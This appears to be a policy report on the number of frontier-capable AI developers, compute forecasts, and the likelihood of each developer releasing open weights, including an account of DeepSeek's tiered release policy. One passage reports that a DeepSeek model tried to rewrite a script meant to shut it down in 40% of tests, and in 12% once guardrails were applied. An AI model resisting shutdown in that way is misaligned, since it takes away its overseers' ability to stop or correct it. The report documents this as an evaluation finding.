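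| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 (low precision) | Closed | Passed, barely | 9× | 45× |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | Apache 2.0 | 1.5× | 15× | 75× |
| UAE | K2-V2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | Apache 2.0 | 2× | 20× | 100× |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Apache 2.0 | 4× | 40× | 200× |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B | 2.2 × 10^24 | Open weights, own terms | 5× | 46× | 230× |
| India | Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10^23 | Apache 2.0 | 14× | 135× | 680× |
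| Joint European | EuroLLM-22B | 5.3 × 10^23 | Apache 2.0 | 19× | 190× | 940× |

Several of these runs date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones such as K2 Horizon may have used more compute. Even if the compute figures were ten times too low, all of these runs would still be smaller than the largest known run. The gap in ability is smaller than the last column suggests, as Motif 3's tenth place shows.

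### Why they publish

Seven of the eight models in the table have public weights. The usual reason given for national programmes is independence from foreign models. Kan and colleagues point out that in 2026 the American government temporarily blocked Claude Fable 5 and delayed other models, so a country that relied on them could lose access through no fault of its own. Foreign open models only partly solve this problem, because their developers may stop releasing weights and their licences are getting stricter. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models has to negotiate with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3.

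Independence is a good reason for a government to train a model but a weaker reason to publish it, because a government with its own weights is independent whether or not anyone else has a copy. The case for release depends more on adoption. Companies and public agencies can run an open model on their own machines and adapt it without asking permission, which helps a national model compete with better-known foreign ones. LG AI Research gave "openness and adoption" as its reason for moving K-EXAONE 2.0 to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom likewise hopes to speed up the use of AI in Korean industry, government and universities.

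Public funding is another reason to release the weights, since taxpayers can reasonably expect to use what they paid for. Prestige is also a motive, because a published model can climb international rankings, while a closed one from a small country may attract little notice. When South Korea's vice science minister announced the August results, he described the country as one of the world's three leading AI powers. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) defines sovereign AI for Korea as an "openly available" national model.

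Motif's licence requires written permission for commercial use, while Upstage wants derived models to carry the name Solar (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). These conditions matter to businesses, but they make no difference to a limit on release, because a criminal who downloads the files can ignore them.

Some programmes may become less open as their models improve. South Korea's frontier project would be an equity investment with returns for the public, and private partners will want a return too. Publishing the weights would make those returns harder to earn, though not impossible. The science minister has also justified the project partly by the need to respond to cyber threats, and a model that is good at defending networks can usually attack them too. Mistral, though known for openness, has withheld the weights of some commercial models.

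Governments can achieve most of what they want from publishing weights in other ways. A government could give the weights to domestic companies under contract, although each additional holder raises the risk of a leak. Guaranteed access to foreign frontier models would weaken the case for independence, but only if the guarantee also bound the American government. A middle power might accept a limit on release in exchange for a guarantee of this kind. Without one, the limit would mainly protect the lead of countries that already have the best models, and a government that has spent billions to escape dependence on them would have little reason to agree.

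### New holdouts or permanent followers

Kan and colleagues expect that every major state will have to decide whether to train its own model, and they think the Korean results show that a decent one may cost less than most people assume. Motif is evidence for the lower cost, since it reached tenth place about eighteen months after its founding with roughly a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. If a dozen governments paid for teams like that, and most published their models out of habit, there would be several new potential holdouts from a limit on release by the end of the decade.

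The opposing view is that these countries will always be catching up. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, whom Lee quotes on the Korean plan, says that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". If the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, it will reach between 1.4 × 10^28 and 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. South Korea's 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then be an eighth to a quarter of the compute needed for a run one-tenth the size of the largest. More efficient use of the chips could narrow that gap, but the project has no budget yet, and delays could easily widen it.

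Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of limit. Few middle powers are likely to train a model before 2029 that would be covered by a limit that moves with the frontier. Falling costs matter more for a limit fixed at today's level of capability. If costs fall fourfold each year, as assumed earlier, matching today's frontier three years from now would cost about $160 million, including experiments. That is well within South Korea's proposed budget, and within reach of France, Japan and the Gulf states.

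Even with money and chips, middle powers face a shortage of experienced staff, and their governments often change plans. India and the joint European projects are also still far from the frontier. A reasonable guess is that two to four middle powers will have a developer able to match today's frontier by the end of 2029, with France and South Korea the most likely. The rough count of sixteen developers for 10^25 FLOP already includes Mistral, so not all of these developers would add to that count.

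A small number of national developers could still matter a great deal if they are especially likely to publish. Suppose that ten established developers each have a 1% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, so the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Adding four national developers with a 5% chance each would raise it to 26%, although they make up less than a third of the 14 developers. These numbers are illustrative, and a government that joined an agreement would presumably make its developers less likely to publish.

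### What a chip supplier could demand

Nearly all these programmes depend on American chips. Apertus and the Korean, Mistral and Sarvam models all used Nvidia hardware, and 83% of the public money in South Korea's frontier plan goes to Nvidia chips. Upstage works with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, but no domestic alternative has yet replaced Nvidia for training at this scale.

Nvidia has little reason to restrain its customers, since it would rather sell to many governments than to a few American firms. Kan and colleagues call it the largest supporter of sovereign AI. Any restraint would have to come from the American government, which can refuse exports or attach conditions to them. It already required security and reporting measures for the chips it approved for Humain and G42. Requiring buyers to promise not to publish the weights of models above some level of capability would be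 a new kind of condition, and an odd one for an administration that has encouraged American companies to release open models.

The threat to withhold chips works only while a country still wants more of them. Let B be the value a government places on a release, V the loss it would suffer without future chips, and s the chance that the supplier carries out the threat. The threat deters release if

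**s × V > B**

If a release is worth $500 million to the government and losing the next generation of chips would cost it $3 billion, the threat of a cutoff deters release only if the chance that the supplier will carry it out is at least one in six. Chips wear out and newer ones are much better, so future supply stays valuable to a country that wants to keep up. It is worth less to a country that has already trained the model it wanted or could buy from Huawei instead.

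Nvidia's chips need advanced memory that comes largely from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, so the United States could not cut off South Korea's chip supply without risking harm to its own AI companies. Switzerland and the Gulf states have no comparable leverage. Programmes that rent chips from an American cloud company are the most exposed to an embargo, because the company can end their access immediately, whereas chips already in a national data centre would keep working.

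## Forecasts of how fast the pool will grow

National programmes may add a few frontier developers by the end of the decade, but most newcomers will probably be companies. Two forecasts from spring 2025 give some idea of the pace, though they predict how many models will pass a compute threshold rather than how many organisations will train them. Both extrapolate from Epoch AI's list of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

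### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) begins with the largest training run of each year:

**largest run = spending on hardware × speed per dollar × running time**

At the start of 2025, the largest clusters cost about $3 billion. If an H100 costs $36,000 with its share of the servers and network, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 3. In the median scenario, spending grows about threefold a year, while speed per dollar and running time increase more slowly. Together, these increase the compute used in the largest run 4.6-fold a year.

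The next step is to allocate compute among all the other models. Epoch AI compared each notable model from 2010 to 2024 with the largest run of its time. A few used nearly as much compute, and most used far less. Epoch AI assumes that future models will follow roughly the same distribution, but adjusts the top end to set how many fall within a tenth of the largest run.

Finally, for each year, the projection draws as many models from this distribution as the number of notable models expected that year, and counts those above the threshold. In the median scenario, the number of notable models grows 18% a year and reaches 162 in 2030. The number above the threshold grows much faster because the largest run keeps growing while the threshold stays fixed. To pass 10^26 FLOP, a model needs a tenth of the largest run's compute when that run takes 10^27 FLOP, but only a hundredth when it takes 10^28,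 so many more models qualify.

The median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with the largest cluster of 2030 costing $200 billion. In a conservative scenario, investment stalls and that cluster costs $30 billion, which gives 10 models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, it costs $1 trillion, and the counts rise to 80 and 528.

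Epoch AI checked the method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019. That is encouraging, but the check used a simpler version that extended the trend in training compute directly, so it didn't test the assumptions about investment. The shape of the distribution is another weak point, because it varies so much from year to year that using the data for 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count twofold.

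### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute used for AI, which they expect to grow 4.1-fold a year. They get this figure by averaging a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth with the historical rate of 6.3-fold, giving the forecast three times the weight. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

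They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest run, and about 9% went to models in the next tenfold range down. They assume this pattern continues, and add simulated models to each range until its share is used up.

The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. The two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP nearly agree for 2026 and then diverge.

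| End of | Epoch AI, median (range of scenarios) | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 30 (10 to 80) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | No figure | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 2029 | 235 (61 to 528) | No forecast |

For models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, Kumar and Manning's median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, as mentioned earlier. The 90% intervals run from 6 or 7 up to as many as 35. This steadiness comes mostly from one assumption. Let s be the share of all training compute that the largest run uses, and a the average size of the models in the top range as a fraction of that run. The number of models in the range is then roughly

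**0.9 / (s × a)**

Total compute cancels out of the formula, so growth in compute alone doesn't change the number of models. Kumar and Manning's middle value for s, the largest run's share of training compute, is about 16%. With that value and a = 0.4, the formula gives 14 models. With the same a, it gives 45 models if the largest run's share is 5%, and four or five if it is half.

The count near the frontier therefore depends mainly on how concentrated training becomes. Kumar and Manning gave more weight to low values of s because they expected more developers to compete at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Inflection had already lost most of its staff by then, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so those examples now support that expectation less.

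### How the forecasts look in late 2026

At the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the available evidence fits Kumar and Manning's forecast well. Their forecasting model gives 23 AI models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, and Epoch AI had listed 33 by about June 2025. Nobody seems to have published a newer tally. Epoch AI's list had grown by nine in about half a year, and at that pace it would reach a little over 60 by the end of 2026. That is below Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 but within their interval of 51 to 119, so they could be right even if releases have not sped up.

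The forecasts are harder to judge at the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Shen and Lim counted three models at that scale in autumn 2025, which is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and well below Epoch AI's projection of ten. The forecasts for the end of 2026 are 24 and 30, but the public record still contains only the handful of models described earlier.

Missing information probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that it has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Both forecasts also cover only models that become public, so they would be too high if companies kept their largest models internal, even with just as many organisations able to train them.

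The leading developers had enough chips to train the 17 new models that Kumar and Manning's median forecast requires in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had computing power equal to 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training that year, and final runs accounted for about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. If all five divided their compute the same way, they had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s for final runs. In a year, those could complete almost 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 16 runs three times that size.

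But developers may not have used their chips this way. According to Transformer, companies were reportedly no longer getting enough from ever larger pre-training runs, and GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. The estimate above also puts only 5% of the five developers' compute into final training runs, while Kumar and Manning assume 40%. That difference may matter less because they fit their model to the number of AI models that developers had released. Still, if experiments and serving customers take a growing share of compute, there will be fewer large runs than they forecast.

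If each of the five developers has trained two to five models above 10^26 FLOP, the total is 10 to 25, not counting other developers' models. The forecasts would then be in roughly the right range, perhaps somewhat too high. The small public count isn't good evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

### How many organisations 165 models would mean

The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from twelve organisations, an average of 2.75 each. If that ratio held, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 would mean 60 organisations, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP would mean about 29.

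The number of models per organisation will probably rise, because each organisation that stays in the business keeps adding models but is still only one potential releaser. The ratio was one in March 2023, when GPT-4 became the first model above 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 19 models between them, and the other nine organisations had 14.

If those three kept releasing models at the same pace, they would add about 30 by the end of 2028, leaving 102 of the 132 new models for everyone else. Twenty other organisations could produce those by each training a new model about every eight months. The total would be 23 organisations, fewer than half as many as the constant ratio implies. Kumar and Manning's forecast is compatible with either number.

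The forecasts could also be too low, because they cover only notable models, which Epoch AI defines by criteria such as record results, many citations or more than a million monthly users. Models from developers far from the frontier often meet none of these criteria. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. By the end of 2028, 10^25 FLOP will probably be at least as far behind the largest training run as 10^23 was in 2025, so the forecast for 10^25 could miss many models. Most of these would probably come from small developers, including national programmes that train one large model and stop.

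Extrapolating the number of organisations directly avoids the need for the ratio. The number rose from one to twelve between March 2023 and mid-2025, or by about five a year. At that pace, it would reach 29 by the end of 2028. Entry could speed up as costs fall, as it did at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI knew of two models above that threshold in 2017, five in 2020, 32 in 2022 and 127 in 2024. But more organisations will give up or merge as the group grows. A reasonable guess is that 25 to 40 organisations will be able to train a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from a rough count of sixteen today.

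That is also a better guide than the forecast for 10^26 if the limit is based on what a model can do. With the efficiency gains estimated earlier, a result that takes 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 will take about 10^25 two years later. Most of those organisations could then afford the computing needed to match it, though they would also need skilled staff.

### Concentration of compute

The largest training runs are getting more expensive, which makes it harder for newcomers to reach the frontier. However, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that limits on power, capital and data may be slowing the growth in frontier computing.

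The leading developers are also gaining compute faster than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 15% to 20%. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of the previous two years, while the global stock tripled in 2025.

The difference in growth seems to have continued. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing about 2.5-fold. These rates are not quite comparable, because chip rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, so some of the extra spending only covered higher prices. But the two companies can easily afford to outbid smaller rivals. Their combined annualised revenue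 rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026).

They can also borrow more than most newcomers could. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's plans for American data centres. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, expand a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and such growth would be hard to sustain. Once the two companies used most of the world's chips, they could keep growing at that pace only if the whole industry did too. To quadruple compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

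Even in that extreme case, everyone else would have about 60 times as much compute after five years as they have today if the global stock tripled each year. The stock would be 243 times larger, while their share of it would fall from 80% to 20%. Concentration therefore mostly affects who can stay near the frontier.

China is already in a similar position. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that this share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. A training run in Horinger would therefore use less than a tenth of the computation of an equally long run on all of Colossus 2. But a site the size of Horinger could still train models above 10^25 FLOP in days.

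The industry looks less concentrated when measured by use. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares of a market and reaches 10,000 when one company has all of it. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, the same as a market split equally among almost nine providers. But a provider can have many users without being able to afford the next frontier run. Akimitsu finds much more concentration further up the supply chain. The advanced packaging that AI chips need scores 8,100, and one company does nearly all of it. A packaging shortage would probably hurt newcomers most, since the biggest buyers can order further ahead.

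Mergers and changes of business don't always remove a developer from the pool. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal shifted compute to a leading developer, but SpaceX also planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. SpaceX can still train frontier models and decide whether to publish them, so the pool is no smaller than before the merger.

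### Three, 11 or 56 models near the frontier

Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The median scenario gives 11, based on historical growth of 11% a year. The conservative scenario gives 3, the historical median, which Epoch AI chose because the upward trend is weak. The aggressive scenario gives 56, assuming that 18% of all notable models will meet the one-tenth threshold.

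Epoch AI links the conservative figure of three models to one or two developers, or 1.5 to three models each. The same ratio gives a rough estimate of the number of developers in the other scenarios.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster | Models near the frontier in 2030 | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 4 to 7 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 19 to 37 |

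The extremes are less likely than the middle because they pair a cheap frontier with few competitors and an expensive one with many. In the conservative scenario, the largest cluster costs $30 billion, so a developer could build one a tenth as large for about $3 billion. Many companies could pay that, yet this scenario has the fewest developers near the frontier. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, and at least 19 organisations would each have to find $100 billion to build one a tenth as large. Epoch AI calculates that all the training in this scenario would need up to $13 trillion of hardware and 700 gigawatts of power, and considers it possible but unlikely. It says the conservative scenario isn't necessarily likely either. The scenarios are useful outer limits for the number of models above 10^26, but a poor guide to how many rivals the leaders will have.

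Four to seven organisations therefore seems the best estimate for 2030, and the lower end is more likely if OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their share of compute. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year, though only to 2028, which would mean about five to eleven organisations at the same ratio of models to organisations. In Epoch AI's median scenario, a newcomer would need a cluster worth about $20 billion, almost six times the public money in South Korea's proposed frontier project.

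## Which developers would release their weights

Perhaps only four to seven organisations will be near the frontier in 2030. This count measures capacity, meaning whether a developer could produce or obtain a frontier-capable model. The odds of a release also depend on each developer's propensity to publish, but a company that has never published a model counts the same here as one that publishes nearly everything.

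The best evidence of which developers would release their weights is what they have released so far. It is an imperfect guide because no international agreement limited them at the time, and most of their open models were months behind the leading models.

### American companies

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Google and OpenAI publish the weights of smaller models but not of their best ones. Google's Gemma 3, from March 2025, has at most 27 billion parameters, while Google keeps the much stronger Gemini models on its own servers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). They were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek seems to have prompted the change. Less than two weeks after R1 came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on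 the wrong side of history" about open source.

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and at most slightly better than other companies' open models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of publishing, so its decision depended partly on what others had already released.

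OpenAI is much less likely to publish its best models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model, and many of those work only while the developer hosts it. The American government may also have a say. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that GPT-5.6 came out only after an official review. Some staff also object to open models on principle. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who thinks a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in that view because it sells access to its models, and both the belief and the commercial interest make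 a release less likely.

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has become more cautious about releasing weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, calls a July 2024 letter by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, one of the clearest explanations of why the company publishes models. Zuckerberg argued that giving models away costs Meta little revenue because it doesn't sell access to them, and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta had published two smaller Llama 4 models and postponed Behemoth, the largest.

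xAI has published old models. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Grok 3 and Grok 4 had already replaced, and Elon Musk promised Grok 3 about six months later. A delay of that kind gives outsiders something to study without giving competitors the company's best work.

Other American companies profit when people run open models. Nvidia sells them chips, Amazon rents them computing power, and Thinking Machines, a start-up, sells customisation. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines published the full weights of its model Inkling in July 2026 but planned to test a smaller version before releasing it. The company acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a release is irreversible. It wants to test models thoroughly, release them in stages, help defenders prepare and find out whether it can remove dangerous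 abilities without making a model less intelligent.

In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Signing the letter doesn't commit Microsoft or Meta to releasing any weights.

### Chinese companies

The Chinese start-ups usually publish the weights of their strongest models. DeepSeek did so with R1 and V4-Pro, Moonshot with Kimi K2 and K3, and Z.ai with most of its GLM series. Moonshot kept its earlier Kimi models closed but changed course in July 2025, six months after R1 made DeepSeek famous. It promised to release K3's weights by 27 July 2026 and published them a day early.

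A shortage of chips is one reason to publish, but there are others. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run an open model on their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the advantage from keeping a model closed is temporary, and that publishing earns respect, which helps a company attract talented staff. These reasons would weaken if a start-up got enough chips to serve its own customers, or if its investors demanded more revenue. Z.ai and MiniMax have had public shareholders since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

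The large platforms release weights more selectively. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. It also kept Qwen3.6-Max hosted-only in April 2026, according to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*. AI Beat is a minor outlet, but its report is consistent with how Alibaba handled Qwen3-Max. In early December 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode (2026) reported alongside *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*. ByteDance published a 36-billion-parameter model in August 2025 but kept its flagship closed.

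This division makes commercial sense for a company with its own data centres, because a popular small model attracts customers to its cloud, where they can pay for the strongest one. But competition can change the policy. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models, but Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 family in June 2025. Li said DeepSeek had taught the company that opening its best models helps people adopt them.

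Concern about hacking may now be pushing the platforms the other way. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to weaken their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make publishing the weights less risky. If such measures work, a company could keep publishing weights without giving away the most dangerous skills. Someone could try to retrain the missing skill, but that should take more work than removing a model's refusals.

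### Public and academic labs

Public and academic labs release their weights because openness is usually their purpose. The Allen Institute for AI added Olmo 3 to its fully open series in November 2025. Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, argues that open models help education, research and competition. The institute can also afford to give its work away, since the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models in August 2025.

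A lab that publishes everything adds little risk while its models are far behind the frontier. The largest Olmo 3 model, for example, has 32 billion parameters, and its training took roughly 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU's threshold. If a government gave such a lab enough computing power to catch up, the lab's willingness to publish would matter a great deal, although the government might then insist on a more cautious policy.

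For each type of developer, the table gives the rough chance that one would release the weights of its strongest model within a year if no agreement were in force. These figures are judgements based on the records above, not measurements.

| Type of developer | Examples | What it publishes | Yearly chance for its strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American labs | Anthropic | No leading models | Under 1% |
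| American firms that publish some models | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta | Mostly smaller or older models | 1–10% |
| Chinese start-ups | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Most of their flagships | 80–95% |
| Large Chinese platforms | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu | Mostly small and medium models | 10–30% |
| Public and academic labs | Allen Institute for AI, the Apertus team | Nearly everything | Over 95% |

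Nvidia, Amazon and Thinking Machines would be well above the range for American firms, but their open models have trailed the frontier by more than those of the best Chinese start-ups. The 5% chance of release used in earlier illustrations fits few of these developers. The high figures for the start-ups also apply to models some months behind the frontier, and DeepSeek has now set out stricter conditions for any model that catches up.

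### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It begins by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek believes openness helps research and the economy, makes models easier to inspect and strengthens society's defences. The policy is meant to preserve those benefits while managing the risks.

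DeepSeek distributes its models through a hosted service and as downloadable weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that hosting a model and releasing its weights now require separate approvals.

DeepSeek assesses every model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control. In each area it considers what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough, as 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek also has to test the model without the safety filters on its servers, because people who download the model won't have them.

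Those filters can make a large difference. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that the provider's guardrails reduced how often a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down, from 40% of tests to 12%.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest model anyone can download and the leading closed models customers can use.

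| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis documents a sufficient safety margin and the committee approves |

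DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, regardless of the model's general ranking. A model with average overall scores could therefore reach L3 because of its hacking skills.

The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. They come from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which has five red lines across the four areas. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek decides how close a model is to a red line by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

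The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, legal, safety and product, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. With each release, DeepSeek must state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open-weight AI, had already proposed release tiers, because people often treat openness as a goal in itself before anyone has shown how to publish weights safely. DeepSeek's version leaves most of the judgement to the company. It has no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the committee had approved a release for good reasons. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety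 conflicts with profit.

On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that the summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and published screenshots of the page before and after. It gave no reason for the removal. The internal policy may still be in force, but relying on that commitment would be unwise because DeepSeek took the summary down within a day.

### One release makes the next easier

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other developers' releases. Let O be the ability of the strongest open model in one risk area, F that of the leading closed model, and c that of DeepSeek's candidate. The candidate is in the middle tier if

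**O ≤ c < F**

Suppose O is 60 on some scale, F is 90 and DeepSeek has a model at 80. That model is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If another developer publishes a model at 85, O rises to 85 and DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although its abilities haven't changed. DeepSeek could then publish it after an ordinary evaluation.

A reasonable argument for this is that a weaker model adds little risk if anyone can already download a stronger one, as Tse and colleagues also argue. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss. But a weaker model can still add risk if it is much cheaper to run or easier to retrain.

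A more serious problem is that the red-line analysis starts only at L2. If a careless developer published a model well past a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model that was also past it without doing this analysis. The ordinary evaluation might still catch the problem, but the policy's strongest protection would not apply. The least cautious developer can therefore lower the requirements for DeepSeek and any other company that adopts the same rule.

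When a company starts selling a stronger closed model, F rises and a candidate can fall from tier L3 to L2. If the leading companies kept their best models internal, F would not rise, and DeepSeek's candidates would reach L3 sooner.

If every developer stopped publishing stronger models, O would stay the same. More and more of DeepSeek's new models would then surpass it and need a red-line analysis, so the policy would support a limit on release as long as every other developer observed that limit. If even one developer kept publishing stronger models, both the limit and the policy would be weaker.

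### Unequal propensities

If actors decide independently but have different propensities, the chance of at least one release is

**P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Suppose ten actors have an average propensity of 5% a year to release their weights. If all ten have the same propensity, the chance that at least one releases in a given year is 40%. If one has a propensity of 41% and the other nine have 1% each, the average is still 5%, but the chance of a release is 46%. For a given average, the chance is lowest when all the actors have the same propensity.

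The total changes less than the effect of removing particular actors.

| Actors in the pool | All equal at 5% | One at 41%, nine at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40% | 46% |
| Without the most likely releaser | 37% | 9% |
| Only the most likely releaser | 5% | 41% |

In the unequal case, removing the nine cautious actors lowers the chance of a release only from 46% to 41%. Persuading the one likely releaser to be as cautious as the others lowers it to about 10%. Someone negotiating a limit on release should therefore spend much more effort on that developer than on identifying every cautious one.

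This advice works only if the negotiator can tell who is likely to release, and that can change quickly. In mid-2024 most people would probably have named Meta. Moonshot had not yet published a leading model, and few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek. Estimates of how likely each developer is to release its weights need frequent updates, and they should assign some probability to release by developers that have always kept their models closed.

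### The unilateralist's curse

A release can also happen when every developer is equally cautious and wants only to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the action's value to everyone and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the action happens even if only the most optimistic member approves of it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone overestimates a harmful action's value by enough to take it.

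Let V be the true value of a release, which is negative if the release is harmful. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is now the cumulative distribution function of the errors, meaning that F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, a single actor wrongly approves with probability

**p = 1 − F(−V)**

With N actors, the chance that at least one approves is

**P = 1 − F(−V)^N**

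If the errors follow a normal distribution and the release would do net harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors, a single actor wrongly releases 16% of the time. With five actors, at least one does so 58% of the time, and with ten, 82% of the time.

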